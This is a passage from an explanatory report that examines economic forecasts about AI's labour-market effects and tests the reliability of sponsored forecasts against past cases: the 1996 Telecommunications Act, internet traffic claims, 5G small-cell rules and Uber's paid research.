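Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, and described AI's effects on the labour market as "small and somewhat mixed". They found signs of an effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and thought most of the transition was probably still to come.

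Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among people whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs but did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still come true, but if McCrory is right, the whole increase it predicts would have to happen in less than three years.

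Unemployment figures can also miss a fall in hiring, since a graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of an office still counts as employed. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The study named AI as a possible cause.

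The size of the gap depends on the baseline. The institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, had earlier counted twice as many missing jobs in finance, information, and professional and business services alone. His *Three Million Missing Jobs* compared employment up to February 2026 with its pre-pandemic trend. But employment in these sectors had fallen only 1.9% from its peak, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). These sectors employ about a fifth of American workers, so that is a loss of roughly 600,000 jobs. The other 2.4 million are jobs that would exist if employment had kept growing at its pre-pandemic pace.

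The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for the whole gap. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, before companies could have replaced many people with it. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) also cites companies correcting for excessive hiring during the pandemic and trying to streamline operations. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected gains from AI that had not yet arrived. The sectors' output kept growing as their workforce shrank, which is consistent with both automation and earlier overhiring.

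### Candour, promotion or influence

Critics told Amodei that he was "just hyping it up", while Huang's reply implied that Amodei wanted to keep competitors out. Amodei says he has a duty to be honest about what is coming. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what Anthropic does.

The best evidence of Anthropic's candour is that it publishes research that undermines its chief executive's forecast. A company that only wanted to alarm people would have little reason to let McCrory report that unemployment had not risen. But Anthropic also wrote that it could not confidently predict AI's capabilities even a few years ahead, which is hard to reconcile with a five-year forecast of unemployment. If Amodei's figures are his sincere best estimate, he should be able to show what they are based on and revise them as evidence accumulates. He should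 also give customers and investors the same estimate he gives Congress.

One reason to think Amodei's warning was promotional is its timing. He gave the interview just after Anthropic released Claude 4, following a day on stage praising what the company's AI could do. By telling employers that AI might soon replace half their junior staff, he also implied that it was worth buying. But executives often give interviews around a launch, and warning of job losses also invites new taxes and public hostility. The evidence of promotion would be stronger if the warnings intensified at each launch and softened when customers objected.

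Anthropic's proposals are a better guide than its warnings to whether it wants to shape the rules in its favour. It already publishes data on how people use Claude, so a duty to report such data would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Its position on tax has softened. In 2025 Amodei called a 3% token tax a reasonable solution. A year later, the company listed levies on AI use among possible responses to unemployment above historical peaks, but said it was not ready to advocate any of them. That caution may be sensible while unemployment is near 4%, but it also postpones the measure that would cost Anthropic most. Lobbying for a bill that set a specific tax rate would be much better evidence of candour than further warnings.

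## Telecommunications forecasts from 1996 to 2018

Amodei's forecast, like most others about AI, is about years that have not arrived yet. Forecasts about older technologies can be tested more fully. Three come from American telecommunications: the millions of jobs that senators expected from a 1996 law, the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, and the investment that regulators expected in 2018 from limiting what cities charged for mobile antennas. Far fewer jobs appeared than promised, and traffic grew far more slowly than claimed. The 2018 forecast is harder to check. There were also good arguments for the 1996 law and the 2018 limits that did not depend on the forecasts.

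### The promise of 3.4 million jobs

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was the first major rewrite of American communications law since 1934. It let local telephone companies, long-distance carriers and cable operators enter one another's markets. The regional "Baby Bells" had held local monopolies since the break-up of AT&T in 1984. The Act allowed them to sell long-distance calls to their local customers once they had opened their networks to rivals.

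The most widely quoted job forecasts came from the WEFA Group, a forecasting firm in Massachusetts. Thierer (1994), in *Senator Dole's Welcome Proposal for Telecommunication Freedom*, reported its estimate that removing all telecommunications regulation would create 3.6 million extra jobs by 2003. WEFA also predicted that the economy would grow by 3.3% a year instead of 2.9%, and that consumers would save about $63 billion a year. Thierer used these forecasts to argue for Senator Bob Dole's draft bill over one that kept more rules. Three decades later, he testified in favour of overriding state AI laws.

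By the Senate's final debate on 1 February 1996, the figure had changed to 3.4 million jobs by 2005, along with a $298 billion increase in GDP. Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky, who had helped negotiate the final bill, credited the study to the Wharton School, according to the Congressional Record (1996). WEFA began at Wharton but had long been a commercial firm, so the credit made the study sound more academic than it was. Ford did not say who had paid for it. He also gave a forecast of more than 32,000 jobs for Kentucky, including 1,000 in mining.

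Senator Pete Domenici told the Senate about a smaller estimate from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which expected deregulation to create 1.4 million service jobs by 2003. He also cited a forecast by the technology writer George Gilder that GDP would rise by as much as $2 trillion over ten years. If WEFA's gain built up evenly to $298 billion in the tenth year, it would total about $1.6 trillion over the ten years, not far below Gilder's figure.

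Ford had said that "full competition" had the potential to create 3.4 million jobs, while Domenici said the jobs "will be created". But the Act did not remove all regulation and could not guarantee full competition. It set out a checklist for the Baby Bells to meet and left the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, to decide when they had met it. WEFA had therefore estimated the effect of a more complete change than the one Congress was voting on.

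### Why Congress passed the Act

The forecasts were prominent in the debate. Larry Pressler, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, called the bill the largest jobs bill in American history, and the committee had printed material from WEFA in the appendix to its *Hearing on Telecommunications Policy Reform* (1995). But Congress had been trying to rewrite the law for years. Senator Ernest Hollings recalled that the Senate had passed a narrower bill in 1991, and that each later attempt had failed when one industry blocked another. In 1994 the House approved a broad reform by 423 votes to 4 (Wexler, *The Fallout From the Telecommunications Act of 1996*, 2005). WEFA's forecast was already circulating when that reform failed in the Senate.

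By 1996 the industries had reached a compromise. Trent Lott, a Republican senator, listed local and long-distance telephone companies, cable operators and broadcasters among the bill's supporters, and another senator joked that whoever had reconciled the telephone companies deserved a Nobel Peace Prize. Republicans had also won control of Congress. They wanted more deregulation than the Democrats had proposed, but had to moderate the bill after President Bill Clinton threatened to veto it. These events explain the Act's timing and contents better than the job forecast does. The forecast gave senators a popular reason to vote for an agreement the industries had already accepted.

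Congress had little time to check the numbers. Senator John Glenn complained that the Congressional Budget Office had received the final text only that morning, too late to estimate what it would cost state and local governments. The Senate passed the bill the same day, 91 to 5. Senator Paul Wellstone, who voted against it, doubted that competition would reach most households and warned of "too much concentration of power". He offered no estimate, but by 2005 mergers had reduced the seven Baby Bells to four.

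### Jobs and prices after 1996

The Act looked like a success at first. Four years after it passed, the FCC reported in *Telecommunications @ the Millennium* that the industry had added 230,000 jobs and $57 billion in revenue. Employment peaked in 2001 and then fell steeply. The US Chamber of Commerce counted 380,500 lost jobs by May 2004, according to RCR Wireless' *U.S. Chamber study shows 212,000 new jobs with effective telecom reform* (2004). Wexler, writing for the campaign group Common Cause, put the loss at 500,000 jobs between 2001 and 2003. The Economic Policy Institute (2004) found that employment at telephone equipment makers had fallen 56% since December 2000. Local carriers had also cut their capital spending by about half from its 2000 peak.

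The Act's effect on jobs should be measured against what employment would have been without it, not against the industry's peak. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, tried to estimate that baseline, according to *Policy Group Says Telecom Act Boosted Employment*. Government statisticians had expected employment in the industry to keep shrinking until at least 2004, but it grew by 5% a year from the Act's passage until April 2001. The Phoenix Center estimated that even after the crash, in July 2003, the industry employed 92,000 more people than it would have without the Act.

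| Who counted | Change in telecommunications jobs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| FCC | +230,000 by early 2000 | 1996 |
| Phoenix Center | +92,000 in July 2003 | An estimate without the Act |
| US Chamber of Commerce | −380,500 by May 2004 | March 2001 |
| Wexler | −500,000 by 2003 | 2001 |

Of the estimates that allow for the crash, the Phoenix Center's is the most favourable to the Act, and it is less than 3% of the 3.4 million jobs WEFA forecast. The two are not directly comparable, because WEFA counted jobs throughout the economy and looked two years further ahead. But for the two to match, each extra telecommunications job would have had to support about 36 jobs elsewhere. The same kind of calculation gave about 2.5 in the Colorado AI study.

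The record on prices is better than critics suggested. Ford had told the Senate that rates would fall by 22%, saving consumers $550 billion over ten years. At a Senate hearing in January 2003, John McCain, who had voted against the Act, said that cable rates had risen 47.2% and local telephone rates 23.2% since 1996, while consumer prices overall had risen 17.4%. After inflation, cable rates rose about 25% and local telephone rates about 5%. However, cable and local calls accounted for only a fifth of the promised savings. The rest was to come from long-distance and mobile calls, whose prices fell sharply. Those prices had also been falling before 1996, so the Act was not responsible for the whole decline.

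Some of the checking was careless too. Wexler attributed the forecasts of new jobs and $2 trillion in growth to industry, but in the speech she cites, Domenici credited them to the president's advisers and Gilder. She also compared the promised $2 trillion in GDP with a $2 trillion fall in the market value of telecommunications companies. Market value reflects what investors expect companies to earn in future, so a fall in it does not cancel out a year's production.

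### Was the policy sound?

Some evidence for competition was more modest than WEFA's and easier to verify. John Mayo, an economist at the University of Tennessee, gave the Senate committee research comparing states that allowed competition on shorter long-distance routes with states that prohibited it. Prices were about 7.5% higher where competition was illegal, and opening the market had no significant effect on local rates. A senator could have supported the Act on that evidence without expecting it to create millions of jobs.

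The Act's defenders and critics disagreed mainly about the rules for sharing local networks. The Phoenix Center credited nearly all the job growth to new local telephone companies, which depended on those rules. A telecommunications consultant writing for the Economic Policy Institute blamed the rules for the industry's losses and wanted the established companies to charge their rivals more. Wexler blamed the Baby Bells for fighting in court to keep rivals out. Each explanation lets someone say that the forecast failed because the government never properly carried out the policy.

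The failure did not make people wary of such forecasts. The Chamber published its count of lost jobs together with a new forecast that further deregulation would create 212,000 jobs. The Economic Policy Institute cited two studies predicting 1.2 million jobs from investment in high-speed networks.

### Doubling every 100 days

Unlike WEFA's forecast, which came from an economic model, the most influential number of the internet boom was a remark about one company's network. UUNET, owned by the telephone company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links that carry traffic between smaller networks. In April 1998, a US Commerce Department report on the digital economy attributed to UUNET an estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days.

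In *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network operators, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko traced the claim back through its sources. The department had cited a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. In a later message, Odlyzko added that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had talked only about UUNET's own network, and mostly about its capacity, meaning how much traffic it could carry. A company can double its capacity without doubling its traffic, and it can grow faster than the whole internet by winning customers from other companies.

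Later reports of the claim left out these limits. The Associated Press wrote in 1998 that "the government said" traffic was doubling every 100 days. Reed Hundt, who had chaired the FCC when the 1996 Act passed, wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Business Week also made the claim that October, according to Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth*. None of these sources gave measurements of the whole internet.

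Jessica Yu (2010) defended UUNET in the same mailing-list discussion, recalling that the statement described UUNET's traffic over a limited period. Yu thought it unfair to assume that anyone meant to mislead the public. This is a reasonable defence of the engineers, but it does not excuse the department for applying one firm's estimate to the entire internet.

### What the traffic measurements showed

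Six months after the Commerce Department's report, *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Odlyzko worked for AT&T, a competitor of WorldCom, but the difference between the two growth rates was too large to blame on a rival's bias. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in one year and about 25,000-fold in four years, compared with 16-fold in four years if it doubles annually. A company that built for the faster rate would have more than six times the capacity it needed after one year, and nearly 40 times after two.

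Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. The network research group CAIDA calculated that doubling every 90 days for six years would multiply traffic by about 16 million. Even with 500 million users, each would have had to use 1.5 megabits a second around the clock, when most people connected for about an hour a day through modems roughly fifty times slower. CAIDA thought traffic might have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996, which would explain how the belief began. It estimated that traffic doubled every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the decade.

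The correction spread slowly because few people could verify either figure. Public traffic data had ended in 1995, when the government retired the backbone it funded, and private operators kept their figures secret. The government therefore relied on a company for a number it could once measure itself. The Justice Department collected better statistics when it reviewed WorldCom's plan to merge with its rival Sprint, but did not publish them.

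The claim had little visible effect on government decisions. The Clinton administration had already announced in July 1997, nine months before the Commerce Department's report, that private companies should lead the development of electronic commerce. Odlyzko argued in *Internet growth* that even annual doubling was unprecedented and called for new ways of planning, so a government that wanted to encourage the internet could have made its case with the correct figure. The error was a greater risk to investors, who had to decide how much network to pay for.

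### The fibre crash and the cheap capacity it left

In the late 1990s telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers could use. Improved equipment also let each strand carry much more data, so capacity would have grown quickly even without new cable. When demand fell short, prices collapsed and many companies could not repay their loans. The Economic Policy Institute estimated the industry's additional debt at nearly $1 trillion. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after revealing an enormous accounting fraud.

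The traffic claim was only one cause of the overbuilding. Easy credit would have encouraged companies to build too much anyway, and several were racing to connect the same cities. New local telephone companies had also borrowed heavily to enter markets that the Baby Bells were slow to open. But the claim made a reckless plan look cautious, because enough fibre for several years of normal growth could seem barely adequate to an investor who believed in 12-fold annual growth. A 1999 forecast of the internet's electricity use also proved far too high.

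Much of the unused fibre later proved valuable. Buyers acquired bankrupt companies' networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build and could therefore sell capacity cheaply, which helped video streaming and cloud computing to grow. This is the best defence of the boom, which may have benefited society in the long run. It is a weaker defence of the claim, because the investors and workers who bore the losses were not the people who later enjoyed cheap video. Fibre also stays useful for decades, whereas equipment with a shorter life would have lost its value before demand caught up.

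### Accenture's estimates for 5G

In 2018, regulators used industry forecasts to justify overriding local rules. Mobile companies preparing for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, planned to install many "small cells", compact antennas fixed to lampposts and utility poles. They complained that cities charged too much for access and took too long to approve applications.

In 2018, CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, commissioned two studies from Accenture. The earlier one, *CTIA Small Cell Deployment Regulatory Review*, estimated that federal historic and environmental reviews cost $36 million in 2017 and would cost a total of $2.43 billion from 2018 to 2026 as companies installed more antennas. It also estimated that reducing the share of small cells that needed a review by two-thirds would save $1.56 billion. The estimate appeared on 13 March, nine days before the FCC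 was due to vote on exempting small cells from some of these reviews, according to TelecomTV's *Modernizing FCC siting rules would jumpstart 5G investment & deployment* (2018).

The same day, the FCC (2018) issued a press release whose headline said its order "Creates 17,000 Jobs", but the text, citing industry statistics, said the savings "could" create them. The Free State Foundation's *Commissioner Carr's Proposal Would Create At Least $1.56 Billion in 5G Investment* (2018) treated the whole saving as new investment, although a company might also use it to pay dividends or reduce debt. Even if carriers invested all $1.56 billion, that would be about $92,000 for each of the 17,000 jobs, roughly enough to employ each person for one year. Spread over the nine years of the forecast, the money would support about 1,900 jobs at a time.

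A federal appeals court struck down that exemption in August 2019. It found that the FCC had not properly considered the possible harm from dropping the reviews or the benefits they had brought. Accenture's estimate also left out both, because it measured only what the reviews cost the industry.

Accenture published its other study for CTIA in July 2018. The company had forecast in 2017 that 5G would add $500 billion to GDP and create 3 million jobs. Accenture (2018) adjusted the model behind that forecast to estimate that building the networks 12 months sooner would be worth another $100 billion. Federal, state and local governments would all have to grant approvals faster to reach that figure, so no single rule would produce the entire gain.

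### Corning's estimate and the city fees

Corning, which makes optical fibre and would profit from faster construction, told the FCC on 29 August 2018 that lower city fees could save $2.1 billion over five years, or $7,900 for each small cell, according to Benton's *Corning Report on Small Cell Fees*. These figures imply that Corning expected companies to build about 266,000 small cells, and with half as many the saving would halve. In September, Corning reduced its estimate of the saving to $2 billion but predicted $2.4 billion of extra investment, 97% of it in rural and suburban areas, because lower fees would make more neighbourhoods profitable to serve.

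The FCC used Corning's figures when it adopted the fee order on 26 September. The order limited cities' fees to their reasonable costs. The FCC presumed that fees were acceptable up to $270 a year for each small cell and $500 for an application covering up to five. The order also gave cities 60 or 90 days to decide on most applications and restricted their requirements for an antenna's appearance.

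A lower fee moves money from a city's budget to a mobile company. San Jose, for example, had negotiated agreements with AT&T and Verizon and used the income to help poorer residents get online. Corning counted the mobile companies' gain, but society benefits only if the companies build something worthwhile that they would not have built otherwise. Jessica Rosenworcel, an FCC commissioner who dissented from much of the order, objected that no carrier had promised to spend more in rural areas as a result.

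ITIF, the think tank whose research centre later produced the €31 billion estimate for the EU's AI Act, defended the fee limits (ITIF 2018). It acknowledged that mayors would lose significant income, but argued that a city acting in its own interest would charge the highest price at which a company would still build, even if that slowed the national network. This argument does not depend on Corning's $2.4 billion figure. A city often controls the only suitable poles on a street, and regulators commonly limit what the owner of an essential facility can charge. Cities could reply that private landlords can charge market rents for antenna sites, and that taxpayers should not have to accept less for public property.

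### Influence on the order and the appeal

The forecasts probably did not decide the FCC's position. The Smart Communities and Special Districts Coalition (2018), which represented local governments, noted in its objection to the draft order that it had submitted comments in March and June 2017, so the FCC was considering the issue well before Corning estimated the savings. About twenty states had also passed laws to speed up small-cell construction, many of which limited fees. The FCC based its $270 figure on those laws and its existing formula for utility poles, so Corning's forecast supported the limit but did not determine its level. The commission's Republican majority already favoured deregulation, and the wireless industry had lobbied for it.

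Cities challenged the order, and in August 2020 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the fee limits and deadlines but struck down some of the restrictions on cities' rules about appearance. Two of the three judges accepted the FCC's view that high fees in some cities could hold back construction across the country. The third thought the FCC had not shown that every fee above cost effectively prevented companies from providing service. The court was deciding whether the FCC had acted reasonably under the law, so its ruling did not establish that the $2.4 billion would arrive. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021.

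Total investment cannot show whether Corning was right. American wireless companies were investing roughly $30 billion a year when the order took effect, so an extra $2.4 billion over five years would be less than 2% of the total. Spending rose after 2020, but carriers had just paid $81 billion for new radio frequencies, which they put into use largely on existing towers. A better test would compare the number of small cells built in cities that had to cut their fees with the number built in similar cities whose fees were already below the limit. Researchers would need fee and antenna records from both groups, which the FCC could have required companies to supply in return for the lower fees.

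## Ride-hailing and the evidence on paid research

Readers of a paid study, such as Accenture's on 5G, can rarely see what the sponsor and the authors discussed before the work began. The ride-hailing company Uber is an exception. In July 2022 journalists published the Uber Files, based on 124,000 internal documents that Mark MacGann, a former Uber lobbyist, had leaked. The documents show that Uber paid economists in France and the United States for studies it could use in lobbying, and that some of the French authors discussed favourable conclusions with Uber before starting work. They do not show that any published figure was false, and most of Uber's known contacts with French ministers took place before the studies appeared.

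### What Uber's drivers earned

Uber paid the French economists Augustin Landier and David Thesmar €100,000 for a study of its drivers, which appeared in March 2016 with an Uber employee as co-author. It found that 25% of drivers had been unemployed before they joined and that 71% got most of their income through Uber. Drivers took in an average of €19.90 an hour, about twice the gross minimum wage of €9.67. A French parliamentary inquiry criticised the study for not making clear enough that drivers had to pay for their car, fuel and insurance out of this money (Assemblée nationale, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête*, 2023).

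Thesmar defended the study under oath, according to the hearing transcript (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission d’enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files*, 2023). He said it mentioned these costs and never claimed that drivers earned twice the minimum wage. He said that after costs they certainly did not, and that he did not know whether they earned more than the minimum wage at all. He thought net earnings would have been very hard to estimate. But a minister needed that figure most to judge whether these were good jobs, and the authors could have asked about costs in their own survey, which roughly 700 drivers answered.

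MacGann told the inquiry that Uber had carefully selected the data it gave economists, so that the results matched what it had ordered. Critics complained that the data left out drivers who had quit before 2015. The inquiry's president, Benjamin Haddad, replied that a company's average wage does not include former employees either. This is a good defence if the aim is to describe the people driving in 2015, but the average would overstate what a new driver could expect, because the study found that drivers with low takings tended to quit. Landier and Thesmar said they had seen no sign of manipulated data. Other researchers could not check, because a confidentiality agreement prevented Landier and Thesmar from sharing the data.

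### Conclusions before the research

In February 2015, nine months before he signed the contract, Landier wrote to Uber that a report could be "actionable for direct PR", according to The Nation's *The Best Economists Uber Could Buy*. He also listed promising themes, including that Uber created "good" jobs. In March, a member of Uber's public affairs team wrote that the company badly lacked academic evidence for its arguments in France.

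Researchers often expect a particular answer before they start, which is not improper in itself, but Uber also chose this study's subject and could decide whether to publish it. Landier answered that this arrangement was normal for consulting, that the first page named Uber as the sponsor, and that he had never called the study independent. Thesmar told the inquiry that the study's conclusions did not claim to be objective but that its contents were correct.

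The consultancy Asterès charged Uber only €10,000 for a study that was closer to a forecast. In January 2016, Asterès said that suitable rules could create more than 100,000 driving jobs in France. The country had one taxi or ride-hailing driver for every 1,000 people, compared with four in England. With about 66 million people, it would have needed nearly 200,000 more drivers to match England, and Asterès's figure was about half of that. But regulation is only one possible reason for the difference, because demand for drivers also depends on public transport, car ownership and where people live.

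Asterès's founder, Nicolas Bouzou, said that his contract ruled out promising a result and that the study had gone against Uber's interests by calling for an end to its tax avoidance. But before signing it, he had proposed a paper that would "demonstrate" Uber's contribution to the economy, according to emails seen by the newspaper Le Monde. A later Asterès study for Uber, *L'impact socio-économique d'Uber* (2022), credited Uber's ride-hailing service with about 24,000 French jobs. The figure covers only Uber, not the whole market, so it does not test the earlier forecast.

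Uber did not always get flattering results from the research it funded. The transport research firm 6t surveyed Uber users around Paris for a study published in 2018. It estimated that Uber's drivers accounted for 2.4% of the region's daily traffic, and that people who gave up a car because of Uber had removed 1.5% to 3%. The net effect was therefore between a 0.6% fall and a 0.9% rise, so the study did not show that Uber reduced traffic. 6t collected its own data, although Uber sent out the questionnaire, and the study led to an article in a peer-reviewed journal.

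In the United States, Uber paid the Princeton economist Alan Krueger, a former White House adviser, $100,000 for a study he wrote with Uber's own economist Jonathan Hall. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a prestigious research organisation, published it as a working paper in 2016. Axios' *$100K got Uber research published in prestigious outlet* (2022) reported that scholars had cited it in 981 articles. The paper disclosed that Krueger was a consultant to Uber when he wrote the first draft, but not how much Uber paid him. The NBER told Axios that its policy required authors to disclose relevant financial interests and that Krueger had disclosed his relationship with Uber.

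### Press coverage and French regulation

The research helped Uber most visibly in the press. In December 2015 Landier told the Sunday newspaper Journal du Dimanche that platforms such as Uber could help reduce unemployment. The article did not mention that he was working for Uber, whose staff had put him forward as an expert. In March 2016 the Financial Times used his study with Thesmar to describe Uber as "a route out of the French banlieues", or poor suburbs. The Nation noted that the Financial Times did not say Uber had sponsored the study and did not deduct the drivers' costs.

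Ministers were interested in Uber's jobs before the economists published anything. On 1 October 2014 Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, met Uber's chief executive, and that evening one of his advisers asked the company how many jobs it could create. Uber answered such questions itself, and by the end of the year it was promising tens of thousands of jobs. It also spent far more on lobbying than on economists. One network of lobbyists reportedly billed it nearly €2.5 million for eight months of work in several countries.

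Members of the inquiry disagreed about what this achieved. Its rapporteur, the left-wing deputy Danielle Simonnet, concluded that Macron had made a secret deal with Uber to ease training requirements for drivers. Haddad, who belonged to Macron's party, denied this in his own contribution to the Assemblée nationale's report. He wrote that Macron had turned down Uber's requests and that later reforms went against Uber's interests. Under either account, the studies could have had little influence. The alleged deal dates from 2015, and the last documented contact between Macron and Uber was in January 2016, the month Asterès published its study and two months before Landier and Thesmar published theirs. Uber may have used the findings to defend itself later that year, but parliament still tightened the rules in December.

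### What payment can do to results

A sponsor can usually influence research without falsifying results, which is riskier. It can choose a convenient question. Landier acknowledged at his hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission d’enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files*, 2023) that his study had not looked at the congestion caused by Uber's cars. A sponsor can also select the data or hold back a study it dislikes. Once a study is out, the sponsor's lobbyists can quote the best number without the qualifications. Other researchers can detect a false result by repeating the analysis, but this will not show them which questions the study left out. ProMarket's *The Uber Files Reveal The Risk of Private Interests Controlling Our Data* (2022) calls private control over which research gets done a subtler and more widespread problem than the payment to Landier.

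Studies in other fields suggest that funding and employment do affect what researchers find. Fabo and colleagues compared research on central banks' bond buying and found that the banks' own economists reported larger benefits than academics did. A review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that manufacturer-funded trials reached favourable conclusions more often than other trials. But these comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of money. Central bankers may understand bond buying better than academics, and a drug company may fund trials only of drugs it already expects to work. Barrios, Zingales and colleagues found that people trust a paper less once they know its authors have a conflict of interest.

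The research on central banks is the closer parallel to AI forecasts, because it also depends on economists' choice of models. AI forecasters have even more freedom, since the outcome is years away and published evidence can support a wide range of values for each input. But who sponsored a forecast doesn't reliably show how large its error is. Facebook paid for an early estimate of AI's gains that was far below PwC's, and the think tank that estimated Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs had no technology company among its largest known funders.

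### PwC's report for Google

Technology companies sometimes pay consultancies to forecast AI's benefits. Google commissioned PwC's *AI works for governments* (2025), which covers emerging economies. PwC estimated that by 2035, AI in the public sector could raise GDP by up to 4%, cut government deficits by up to 22% and lower unemployment by up to 1.5 percentage points, compared with a baseline. These figures are the highest result for each measure among the five countries PwC modelled, so no single country would necessarily see all these gains.

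The 4% GDP figure is surprisingly large given PwC's estimate that AI would raise productivity in public administration and related services by up to 3%. If those services produced a quarter of a country's output, a 3% gain would directly add only 0.75% to GDP, so most of the 4% would have to come from indirect effects. PwC's model includes extra household spending and more demand for computing infrastructure, electricity and training, so it counts some of what a government pays to adopt AI as growth.

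PwC also made a simpler estimate as a reference point. It took Goldman Sachs's forecasts for whole economies and estimated the public sector's part from government spending as a share of GDP. That part averaged 1.82% of GDP. But government spending includes pensions, benefits and interest on debt, which AI does not make more productive, though it might make the offices that handle them more efficient. Governments' share of economic output would be a better measure, and it is smaller. PwC said it presented the two methods only to give a sense of the scale of the benefits.

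PwC was open about Google's role. It named Google on the report's cover and said Google had supplied some of the examples. The report recommended a "cloud-first, AI-forward policy" based on Google's framework. Google sells cloud computing and PwC sells advice on using AI, so both would benefit if governments followed the recommendation.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

Research that a company never publishes is harder to judge. When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, he described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four anonymous sources told the magazine Wired, which published the original report, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects, and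 that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

A named economist who gave up his job over the issue deserves to be taken seriously, but the accusation would be much stronger if it identified a finished study that OpenAI had refused to publish. OpenAI's answer does not settle the matter either, because a team can study more subjects and still avoid unwelcome findings. If a company releases only its favourable results, the overall picture can be misleading even if each paper is accurate.

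### What people inside and outside the industry expect

If money or employment distorts forecasts, people who work on AI should expect more from AI than outsiders do. Karger and colleagues asked both groups the same questions between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They combined the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts" in their main results.

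Respondents forecast American economic growth, first overall and then assuming rapid AI progress. In that scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
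| 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Self-interest alone does not explain this pattern well. For the next few years, AI experts gave the same overall forecast as economists and, assuming rapid progress, the same forecast as superforecasters. Only their long-run forecasts stand out. About half of the AI experts were policy researchers, who usually have less to gain from high expectations of AI than company employees do. Respondents also had little to gain by exaggerating, because the survey reported only group results.

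Inside knowledge could explain part of the long-run gap, but perhaps not much. People who build AI may know better than economists how soon it will improve, but the gap is widest when everyone assumes the same capabilities in 2030. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how the economy would respond, which is economists' area of expertise. However, the scenario does not specify how AI develops after 2030, and insiders may expect faster progress in those years too.

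Selection is at least as plausible an explanation, since someone who expects AI to transform the economy is more likely to choose a career in AI, and perhaps more likely to spend eight hours on a survey about it. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but not the other groups' results. Separate medians for company employees and policy researchers would help show whether working for an AI company affects people's forecasts.

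The study also had a sponsor, Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI. The main results do little to support alarm, since the median respondent in every group expected only a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, in line with an ageing population. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment therefore seems to have been unusual even among people who work on AI, although unemployment is a different measure. The survey closed before much of 2026's progress in AI, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

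### Making paid forecasts easier to check

Disclosure is the easiest remedy but probably the weakest. Both French studies named Uber at the front, but press coverage still left the name out. Disclosure would be more useful if authors stated the fee, who supplied the data and whether the sponsor could block publication, and if they mentioned the relationship in interviews. Simonnet recommended stricter transparency rules for academics who do paid work.

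Open models help more, because a critic can see which assumption the result depends on, as CEPS did with the €31 billion estimate for the EU's AI Act. Company data are harder to open. Thesmar pointed out that detailed records can identify individuals, and that France's statistics office releases such data only after a committee approves the project. Landier suggested that companies could share data with a consortium of researchers. That would have let someone else check the drivers' earnings.

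Forecasters could also register their work by publishing the question and method before they have a result. Sponsors would find it harder to withhold an unwelcome study, because outsiders would know it existed. If OpenAI registered its economists' projects, anyone could count how many it published. Registration would also make a forecast easier to judge afterwards if it names a date and a measurable outcome, as Amodei's does. It would help less with forecasts such as PwC's $15.7 trillion, which are measured against a baseline that nobody can observe.

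In adversarial review, someone with a reason to find fault examines a forecast before it is published, and the criticism appears alongside it. An economist working for the taxi drivers would surely have asked Landier and Thesmar to deduct the cost of the car. According to Thesmar, taxi drivers also used studies to defend their business, so the government could have asked each side to respond to the other's studies. The main difficulty is time, since CEPS took about two months to publish its reply to the €31 billion estimate, while Colorado's legislators met the day after the forecast of 40,000 lost jobs came out. A legislature that wanted such reviews would have to set a deadline for economic estimates well before the vote and give less weight to any that arrived later.

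## Capital spending and electricity: can a forecast make itself true?

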